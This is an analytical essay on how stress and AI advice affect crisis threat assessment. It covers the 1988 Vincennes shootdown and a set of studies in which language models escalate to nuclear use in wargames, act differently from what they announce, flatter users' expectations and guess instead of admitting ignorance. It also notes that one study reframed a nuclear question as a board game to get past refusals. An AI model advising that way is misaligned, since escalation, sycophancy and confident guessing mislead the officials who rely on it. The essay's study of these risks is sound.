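Stress seems to affect how much evidence people look at. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan reported an experiment in which 101 students solved multiple-choice problems, some of them under threat of electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before considering all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Keinan set no time limit, so the threat alone produced these effects. Leaders in a crisis usually have a time limit as well, and time limits made Shaw and Nave's participants worse at solving puzzles unaided.

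Lack of sleep seems to strengthen the biases that come with fear and anger, and officials in a crisis often go for days without much sleep, according to an interview with Lerner (NPR, 2015). Lerner had also run experiments with military and national security experts, according to the broadcast. These participants are closer to the officials who would read a warning, but a radio summary is thin evidence.

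An adviser who looks at only two of six indicators may describe those two accurately, but the danger is that they are usually the ones he was already watching.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had recorded the airliner's position and altitude throughout.

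The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American commanders had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. That morning, Iranian gunboats fired towards the cruiser's helicopter. The *Vincennes* and a frigate, the USS *Montgomery*, closed in and opened fire at 10:13 local time. ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history, says the cruiser was in Iranian territorial waters while it pursued the boats.

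Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Its route led almost directly towards the *Vincennes*. Ten airliners were due to leave the airfield that day, and the report lists eight F-14 patrols from there in the previous eight days, so on an ordinary day a departing aircraft was about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. But the *Vincennes* was in a battle that day, and Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a battle in April.

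The officer responsible for identification checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. He then saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment did not follow the flight automatically and was still set to receive signals from near the airfield. He announced an F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

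Rogers was also directing the gun battle. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the cruiser turned at 30 knots to aim the other, so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks. The crew radioed repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the emergency frequency. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

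When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the crew member who kept the captain's team informed about aircraft began to report that it was descending. The tapes show it climbing: 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,370 feet at 12 miles and 12,950 feet at 10 miles, when the ship fired its first missile. The crew member repeated his warning at every chance and was shouting by the end. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on a display in front of him, but he passed on the report without checking it. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with.

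Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit. On this account, the crew member believed that an F-14 was attacking and perceived a dive because attacking aircraft often dive. Fogarty thought this might have played a major role, but also offered a simpler explanation. The crew member may have called out only the falling distance, which others took for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his display. His own memory of 10,000 feet at ten miles fits such a mix-up. The specialists' explanation is plausible but unproven, because they arrived after the hearings had closed and had to infer the crew's state of mind from testimony.

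Even if the false report began as a slip, three other crew members supported it, though it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. The crew of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, saw the same aircraft. Two of them judged it to be a commercial flight, and their captain decided that it was no threat. This shows that people could read the data correctly at the time, although the *Sides* was in an easier position because the aircraft was not heading for it and it was not in a gun battle.

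Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistaken report of a dive mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the outcome, since the aircraft was close, unidentified and silent, and could have attacked even from 13,000 feet. Within hours of the incident, the crew's mistake had become the official account. Crowe himself had announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes.

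### Had the ship identified an airliner?

The investigation doesn't support the common account of the case, in which the computer was right and the crew overruled it. Kahn and colleagues, for instance, describe a crew that rejected a correct identification by its combat system. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately, but Crowe wrote that it "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked". Its operators could not tell an aircraft's size from the radar. The system did receive the airliner's code, 6760, in the mode that civilian aircraft use, but military aircraft can send such codes too, and Iranian ones had done so. Crew members supplied the labels, with one operator entering the aircraft as unknown and assumed hostile and others identifying it as an F-14.

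The crew misread accurate measurements rather than rejecting a machine's advice, so the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. It is a better example of how little an accurate display helps a crew that already expects an attack. The display's design contributed, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed, so someone had to read it from a smaller display during a gun battle.

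The Navy had an interest in clearing Aegis, its expensive new system, of blame. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, written when the findings leaked, describes officers' fears that the disaster would discredit the system. But the crew of the *Sides* confirmed that the aircraft had been climbing, so the main finding does not depend only on the *Vincennes*'s tapes.

The *Vincennes* case alone can't separate the effect of stress from that of expectation. The duty officer who dismissed the radar report at Pearl Harbor knew of no danger to himself, yet he also fitted the evidence to what he expected. Stress probably made the *Vincennes* crew less likely to check their reading of the evidence, but their expectation determined which mistake they made. The investigators wrote about stress, fatigue and tension but did not measure fear or anger, so the case does not confirm Lerner's experiments on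 those emotions.

### Do machine-made scenarios frighten people?

The displays on the *Vincennes* showed symbols and numbers. Generative AI can turn the same data into a story, with animated missile tracks and an account of what enemy commanders are thinking. James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, proposes that such scenarios will make leaders feel afraid and hurried. In his account, dopamine may make events seem to move faster, and the hormone cortisol makes people more alert to threats. Leaders in this state would then treat one possible future as a forecast.

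There is good evidence that detail makes a scenario seem more likely, even to professionals. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of experts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more probable than the first, because it includes the first, but the average estimates were 0.47 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which could have raised the estimates without any fear.

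There is also evidence that brief images and sounds can change estimates of risk through emotion. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, Lerner said of the national study that brief reminders of media stories were enough to do this. But those reminders concerned real attacks that had killed thousands of people two months earlier. An officer who knows that software invented the pictures might react less.

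A frightening scenario may still influence people's decisions when they are told it is unlikely. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001 how much people would pay, in a hypothetical choice, to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 if the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and $10 if it was 99 per cent. To avoid losing $20, the typical answers at the same probabilities were $1 and $18. Probability made little difference to the answers when the outcome was frightening. A leader who reacted to a possible missile attack in the same way would hardly distinguish an alarm that meant a 1 per cent chance of attack from one that meant a 91 per cent chance.

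The evidence that fear leads to escalation is weaker. In the national study, fear increased support for conciliation and for precautions. Precautions can still escalate a crisis, because an adversary may mistake dispersed aircraft or alerted crews for preparations to attack. So Johnson may be right about the danger even if the frightened leader only wants to be safe.

The rest is conjecture, because nobody appears to have measured hormones or the sense of time in officials reading machine-made scenarios, or tested whether an animation moves them more than a paragraph with the same content. Johnson illustrates the argument with invented crises over Taiwan and Kashmir. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, does the same with an imaginary patrol boat and a false 92 per cent confidence score, and defends fiction as a way to see how emotion and reputation affect decisions.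 Such stories are useful for finding possible failures but can't show how likely those failures are. Readers may overestimate that likelihood, like the forecasters who found the more detailed story more probable.

### Would a calm machine do better?

The political scientist Rose McDermott argued in a 2004 article, *The Feeling of Rationality*, that emotion is part of reasoning because it gives people a fast sense of what matters. If she is right, software without feelings would not necessarily improve judgement, even if fear and anger can distort it. She also wrote the chapter on fear, anger and risk in *Inside the Situation Room* (2026), edited by Yarhi-Milo and Hillary Clinton. Fischhoff holds that emotions can support thinking or confuse it, and can move people to act or paralyse them.

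McDermott drew on neurologists' studies of patients with damage to the front of the brain. In the 1990s Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues found that some of these patients kept their intelligence but lost much of their emotional response to risk. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that paid well at first but lost money overall, while healthy players learned to avoid those decks. Later researchers found that healthy players could often say which decks were bad, so they may not have relied on gut feeling. But the patients show that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good decisions about danger.

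Fear of nuclear war has also restrained leaders. In October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States needed a deterrent and had to prevent such a war. In 1985 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used those words in 1982, so the film, though fictional, strengthened a conviction he already had.

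How fear affects the response to a warning depends on what people are afraid of. Kennedy in 1962 feared a war that neither side wanted, which was a reason to wait, while the KGB officers who designed RYaN feared a surprise attack, which is a reason to act early. Software that reduced both fears equally could remove a useful restraint as well as a dangerous pressure to act early.

An automated system would help most with facts. It doesn't tire or lose track of an aircraft because a gun has jammed, and on the *Vincennes* it could have announced "climbing" each time someone reported a descent. But the ship's computer already showed that the aircraft was climbing, and the crew didn't look at it. A frightened person still has to read the output, and a 70 per cent chance of attack is frightening however it is presented.

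People also have to tell the software how bad each mistake would be. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor, they had to specify how many times worse an unexpected attack would be than an alert. Such a figure reflects how much they fear an attack, even though the program has no emotions.

Calm wording can hide a useful clue. A listener who hears a speaker shout can suspect that the speaker is under strain and may be wrong. Crist thought that the air-defence adviser should have checked the altitude himself, because the reports must have sounded increasingly hysterical. A language model can write a guess and a well-supported finding in the same even prose, so the reader cannot tell them apart by tone.

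## Do language models bring leanings of their own to a crisis?

A language model that always sounds calm may still favour one conclusion over another. Researchers have looked for such leanings mostly by having models play governments in invented crises and counting how often they choose force. These simulations test choices of action, such as whether to mobilise. A threat assessment comes earlier and judges whether the adversary is about to attack. A model could have a leaning on one question but not the other, so one that readily chooses force may still judge the adversary's intentions well.

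### Eight nations and 27 actions

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight invented countries for 14 days, with the same language model running all eight. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. They repeated the game with five models, starting from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

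Each action earned points for severity: minus 2 for a step towards peace, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. By this measure every model escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also used nuclear weapons in about 0.2 per cent of their actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

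The scoring made escalation easy to find, because a country needed six peaceful steps to offset one non-violent escalation. The researchers had also given the countries conflicting aims, and most of the increases between the first day and the last were small enough to be due to chance. It is harder to explain the sudden jumps in some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the score rose by more than half in a single day. Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that would have predicted when these jumps happened.

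### What newer models do

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, used a questionnaire instead of a game. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and varying the countries in them produced 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

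*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, asked eight newer models to advise each of the nine nuclear-armed states. In its 76 escalation scenarios, models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but threats were more common. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged over all the models, it was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. So the earlier pattern, in which models recommended more force when advising the United States, didn't hold for nuclear threats.

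In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategist Kenneth Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's move, announced its own intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a token gesture to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

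| Study | Models | Age of the models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 | About three and a half years |
| Jensen and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B | More than two years |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | One year to a year and a half |
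| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, ERNIE 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 | Ten months to a year and a half |

By December 2026 the leading models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and hardly any published crisis tests had covered that generation. One informal exception is Fitoussi's (2026) blog post *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. In its scenario, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 of the player's civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians who live around it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when those living near the battery were American, in 21 when they came from an invented country, and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it weakly. This is one scenario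 by one blogger, but the gap between 0 and 27 is too wide to be chance.

The models differed in every one of these studies, with no obvious pattern. GLM and ERNIE both come from Chinese developers, yet were at opposite ends of the nuclear benchmark. A ministry that replaces one model with another, as the Pentagon did in Maven, may therefore get more or less warlike advice without intending to.

### Models beside human players

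These rates mean little unless we know what people would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, now at least two years old. They agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so an officer who asked such a model to simulate people who disagree would have got something close to one opinion.

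In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, against groups of American students who had played four crisis simulations in class. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

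That doesn't show that the models chose badly, since the students weren't experts and another class might have disagreed with them just as much as the models did. The models' explanations focused on cooperation, stability and reducing risk, with little reasoning about what an opponent might do, while the actions they chose grew more severe from one round to the next. A reader who judged the advice by its tone would have thought it milder than it was.

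### Leanings in the assessment itself

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the models' forecasts are closer to threat assessment than their moves are, because the forecasts predicted what an opponent would do next. The study scored every action on a scale that ran up to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts were 43 points too mild, Gemini 3 Flash's were 55 points too severe, and Claude Sonnet 4's were within 6 points. If used for warning, GPT-5.2 would have tended to miss threats and Gemini to raise false alarms.

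A model's average behaviour can hide its most important decisions. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats that it did not fully carry out. On the final turn, Gemini cited this habit and forecast an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes. Israeli intelligence made a similar inference in October 1973, after the attack it had expected in May did not come. Payne gives a second example, in which Gemini forecast a nuclear threat and a nuclear war followed. This example is weaker because GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final nuclear warning, which a rule simulating accidents turned into a war, so Gemini's forecast of the choice was nearly right.

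Contradictory reports cause another kind of error. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models' military decisions from 0 to 1, then added conflicting intelligence to the scenarios. When 40 per cent of the intelligence was contradictory, the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one line of reporting, more or less arbitrarily, and ignore the rest. In a headquarters, a summary written that way would leave out the disagreement, much as the Israeli review of 5 October 1973 left out the five analysts who expected war. But the benchmark scored decisions, not summaries, and nobody has checked whether the same models would leave the disagreement out of a summary when a user asked them to keep it.

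### Where a leaning could come from

A model's leanings could come from its training text, the role and instructions a user gives it, or a tendency to agree with the user.

Rivera and colleagues suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that models trained on international relations scholarship may have absorbed more reasons to escalate, because scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that nuclear strategists should now consider, when they write, how models will absorb their work. There is a little indirect evidence for the hypothesis. Rivera and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that had learned from text but had not had the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm. It chose nuclear attacks in about 7 per cent of its actions,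 and the finished GPT-4 never did. But the raw version was erratic in general, and a player picking at random from the 27 actions would also sometimes launch a nuclear attack.

In a threat assessment, the same slant would affect the model's starting estimate of the chance of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of 20 border build-ups ended in war, and that historians wrote ten times as much about each war as about each of the other build-ups. A model whose expectations followed the amount of text would start from about 53 per cent instead of 10, because just over half of the text would concern the two wars. Models don't simply follow the amount of text, and a good one may also have read the statistics on past crises, but nobody seems to have measured how far their estimates do so.

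There is better evidence that instructions and roles matter. In September 2026, War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* described a game between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The AI players avoided war, and did so again after the organisers gave one side, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The article proposes that escalation comes from the game's objective, not the model's disposition. This rests on only a few runs. The article also notes that its players described their moves freely while Payne's chose from a menu, which could explain the different results. The objective and the model's disposition could both contribute, since an objective may bring out reasoning that a model learned from its training text.

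A warning cell would probably give a model an objective too. A prompt that says "you are a warning analyst, and your task is to detect preparations for attack" implies that the error to avoid is missing an attack. KGB officers in London received a similar instruction under RYaN. A model with that prompt might describe a fuel convoy as preparation for an attack, while a model asked to describe the week's military traffic would call it a delivery.

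The names of the countries also affect a model's advice, sometimes for good reason. Pakistan has threatened early use of nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack, and China has promised not to use them first. In a small sample of answers, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* found that a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned this promise. An assessment should take such facts into account, but a minister who doesn't know that the model has already done so may count a neighbour's reputation twice.

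Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), which studied models as tools for business strategy research, found that users' expectations swayed the analysis itself as well as the wording of the conclusion. More capable models were more easily swayed. The setting was not military, but officers also ask leading questions, such as "Is this exercise cover for an attack?"

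A model's tendency to agree with its user can make its warnings much weaker evidence. Suppose a model answers "attack likely" in 80 per cent of cases when an attack is coming and in 20 per cent when it isn't. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises a 10 per cent chance of attack to about 31 per cent. Now suppose that half the time the model agrees with an officer who already expects an attack, regardless of the evidence. It would then answer "attack likely" in 90 per cent of cases when an attack is coming and in 60 per cent when it isn't. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and the same answer raises the chance of attack to only about 14 per cent. The officer sees a confident answer that matches his own view, so he has no reason to discount it.

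Language models that supply historical comparisons could do the same, by finding a precedent for whatever the user already suspects.

### Guessing

A model can also mislead without leaning in any direction, by answering when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures their hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions they don't answer correctly where they give a wrong answer instead of admitting they don't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

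These percentages are shares of the questions a model doesn't know, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If one guesses on 59 per cent of the other 40, it will give about 84 answers, of which 24, or 28 per cent, are wrong. If the other guesses on 4 per cent, it will give about 62 answers, of which 2 are wrong. A staff officer could rely far more on the second model's answers, even though both models know the same amount.

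The firm can measure guessing because it has the answers. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo was answering a question that somebody could check. But an analyst can't look up whether a neighbour's president has decided to attack, so officers can't learn from experience which of a model's statements about intent were guesses.

Refusing to answer wouldn't help them much either. A useful reply might be that the reports don't show whether the army intends to attack, that armies in this position have attacked in about one case in ten, and that two of the five reports come from the same source. It is unclear whether a model that rarely guesses about facts would answer questions about intentions this way, because the published rates cover only questions with known answers.

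### How far the simulations carry over

A model's recommendation has to persuade somebody before it takes effect, unlike a move in a war game. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie add that war games between models produce data about models, not about the people who would fight a war. These are good reasons not to read the 95 per cent figure as a forecast. They are less reassuring about models' assessments, which can influence a meeting without anyone's approval.

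The games can also bring out behaviour that a direct question wouldn't. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models from late 2025 and early 2026 as advisers to Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, and the instructions said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in nearly every run, even when Alpha was about to win without a nuclear strike. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This framing may have removed restraint that a real adviser would have shown.

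Changing the language of the prompt or the reasoning also altered some models' results. With Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries more of the memory of their victims. This fits the idea that models' leanings come from their training text, but doesn't prove it. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese than in English but every time in French and Portuguese, and five of the nine models showed no effect of language.

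A model can give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, all five runs of an escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. This weakens the claim that a model has a fixed leaning, since much of DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear answers came from questions on which its answers varied between runs. It also means that two officers who put the same question to the same model could get opposite advice. Consistency wouldn't make the advice good either, as Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

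If wording changes the results so easily, a user may be able to change them on purpose. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the eight-country game using Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024. Prompting the model to reason privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.4 to 2.8, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

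Their result shows that the rates in the earlier studies aren't fixed properties of the models. But it comes from ten runs per setting of one small model, which they chose because it had little safety training and should have been hard to restrain. Countries still escalated over the fortnight under every setting, though less. The study measured how much the players escalated, but not whether they judged the others correctly or achieved their aims. An instruction to look for ways to de-escalate could make a model play down an invasion that really is coming. Someone who wanted a war could just as easily tell the model to look for ways to escalate, and a leader reading its output would not see either instruction.

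### What researchers have not tested

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research on AI and its governance published from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluated AI in foreign policy. Five dealt with real-world settings, including the studies by Rivera's and Lamparth's teams, and the other seven used substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy. The count is probably somewhat low, because they worked from titles and abstracts, and the five do not include the questionnaire by Jensen and colleagues. Later papers have added to the count, but it is still very small given how many people already use such systems.

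The gap in evidence is widest for threat assessment. A review of open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, found that no paper it covered had measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions (*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, 2026). It also describes a test in which no model could write a report that analysts would accept on a complex question about who was behind a cyberattack. The models did worst at weighing uncertain evidence and stating how confident a reader should be.

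Pozniak and Sania propose a test for software that detects signs of escalation. It would check whether the system's probabilities matched what happened, how many false alarms it raised, whether an adversary could fool it, and whether its assessments kept the caveats in the source reports. They also want researchers to compare people alone, models alone, and the two together. Governments or their suppliers may already have run such tests without publishing the results.

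## Do human and machine errors cancel out or add up?

Officials pair a person with the software partly because they hope each will catch the other's mistakes. This works if the two go wrong on different occasions. If one tends to follow the other, their agreement can make a false warning look well founded.

### What a second opinion is worth

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 tense situations, 200 lead to an attack. A machine flags 90 per cent of those 200 and 10 per cent of the rest, so it raises 180 correct flags and 180 false ones. By Bayes' rule, a flagged situation has a 50 per cent chance of leading to an attack, compared with 10 per cent for all the situations.

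An analyst who is as accurate as the machine then reads the raw reports without knowing about the flag. On average she will see a threat in 162 of the 180 cases where the flag is correct and in 18 of the 180 where it is false. She and the machine therefore agree on a threat in 180 cases, and an attack follows in 162 of them, or 90 per cent.

But she may see the flag before she opens the reports. She then looks for whatever the machine might have noticed, and in an ambiguous file she usually finds something. If she confirms 95 per cent of the correct flags (171 cases) and 80 per cent of the false ones (144 cases), her agreement raises the chance of an attack only from 50 per cent to 54. A commander who thinks she worked independently will expect one in ten of the warnings she confirms to be false, when nearly half are.

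The commander would learn far more from her disagreement than from her agreement. She rejects 45 of the 360 flags, and only 9 of those 45 are real threats, so when she rejects a flag, the chance that the threat is real falls from 50 per cent to 20. A headquarters that dismisses lone objections as a nuisance would lose this information.

The percentages are invented, but they are close to the rates at which Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot's right and wrong answers. People followed wrong advice much less often in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, where they had to answer before seeing any advice.

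The commander's mistake grows as more people agree. In the table's hypothetical case, the same flag goes to several intelligence agencies, and each agency's analyst sees it first and confirms it at the rates above.

| Who expects an attack | Chance of attack if all the judgements are independent | Chance if the analysts have seen the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | 50% | 50% |
| The machine and one agency | 90% | 54% |
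| The machine and two agencies | 98.8% | 59% |
| The machine and four agencies | 99.98% | 67% |

When four agencies agree, a commander who assumes their errors are independent would estimate the chance of a false alarm at about 1 in 6,500, but the actual chance is about 1 in 3.

The agencies might instead feed their own data into separate copies of one model. Their flags would then differ when their data differ, but the copies would share the model's errors. Suppose the model mistakes one in twenty harmless build-ups for an attack whichever agency runs it, perhaps because those build-ups resemble a famous surprise attack. Every copy will flag them. Even if every copy also flags every real attack, unanimous agreement has a likelihood ratio of at most 20 (100 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so it can't raise a 10 per cent chance of attack above 69 per cent, however many agencies agree.

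American agencies made a similar mistake over Iraq without AI, when many reports from one informant, Curveball, seemed to confirm one another. A shared model would be harder to spot than a shared informant, because a reader would have to know which software each agency had used and what its analysts had seen before they wrote.

### How generated scenarios could make a crisis worse

The strategist James Johnson thinks vivid machine-made scenarios will frighten leaders, but his broader argument would hold even if they stayed calm. He starts from the premise that generative AI can produce an account of what the adversary wants and will do next, and repeat the exercise hundreds of times with small changes. He expects officials to treat these accounts as forecasts because the accounts are fluent, include percentages and often match what the officials already believe.

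Johnson derives three mechanisms from these premises. In one, extreme outcomes come to seem normal. If a model often ends a naval confrontation near Taiwan with a Chinese nuclear strike, planners may build that outcome into their plans, and officers who train on the plans will find it less strange. He notes that human analysts have tended to make the opposite error, because forecasts of improbable disasters usually fail and analysts have been reluctant to stake their reputations on them.

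Another mechanism makes guesses about intent look certain. In June 2025, Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar after American air strikes on its territory. It did so in a way that avoided casualties, and American analysts understood this as restraint. Johnson thinks a generative system might have recorded the same attack simply as aggression.

In the remaining mechanism, forecasts change the behaviour they are supposed to predict. Johnson illustrates this with a story set in 2028. An American system estimates an 82 per cent chance of a Chinese missile strike. American forces raise their alert level, a Chinese system interprets this as preparation for an attack, and China mobilises its missile brigades. The American estimate then rises to 95 per cent.

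Evidence that officials will mistake scenarios for forecasts is mixed. The experts in the Carnegie exercise on Taiwan questioned their imaginary assistant closely. Christopher Whyte, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to VCU, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when an AI system had the authority to decide. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much more like people in a traditional crisis. Most nuclear-armed governments have promised not to give AI the authority to decide, and armed forces are adopting it as an aid, the role in which the extra caution largely disappeared.

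The Qatar example is a weak test because Iran had given warning and nobody died, and a current language model that received both facts could easily write that Tehran was signalling restraint. Johnson also wrote his stories with the help of language models, so they are better evidence of how models write about crises than of how crises unfold. He doesn't treat any of the mechanisms as inevitable and accepts that AI could support restraint if institutions designed and used it well.

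RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* offers some evidence on whether models drift towards extremes. Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and of a wider war in 2035. Leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional war, rather than when their state was close to collapse. The strikes usually stayed limited, and the wars mostly ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay argues that analysts should use such runs to map possible paths, not to make predictions.

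These results count against the idea that a model will always escalate to all-out war. But Keay also infers that limited nuclear war is "not purely suicidal", the kind of thought Johnson fears will become ordinary through repetition. Keay's exercises with human players led to the same conclusion about first use, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Keay had drawn on such exercises to build the scenarios and had given the model wargaming material to work from, so the model's judgement was not independent of the human one, just as an analyst's judgement is not independent of the machine's once the analyst has seen its flag.

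### How software could reveal the other side's fear

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler reach a more hopeful conclusion in their 2024 article *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*. They summarise it in a brief for *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection of policy recommendations from an Australian research project.

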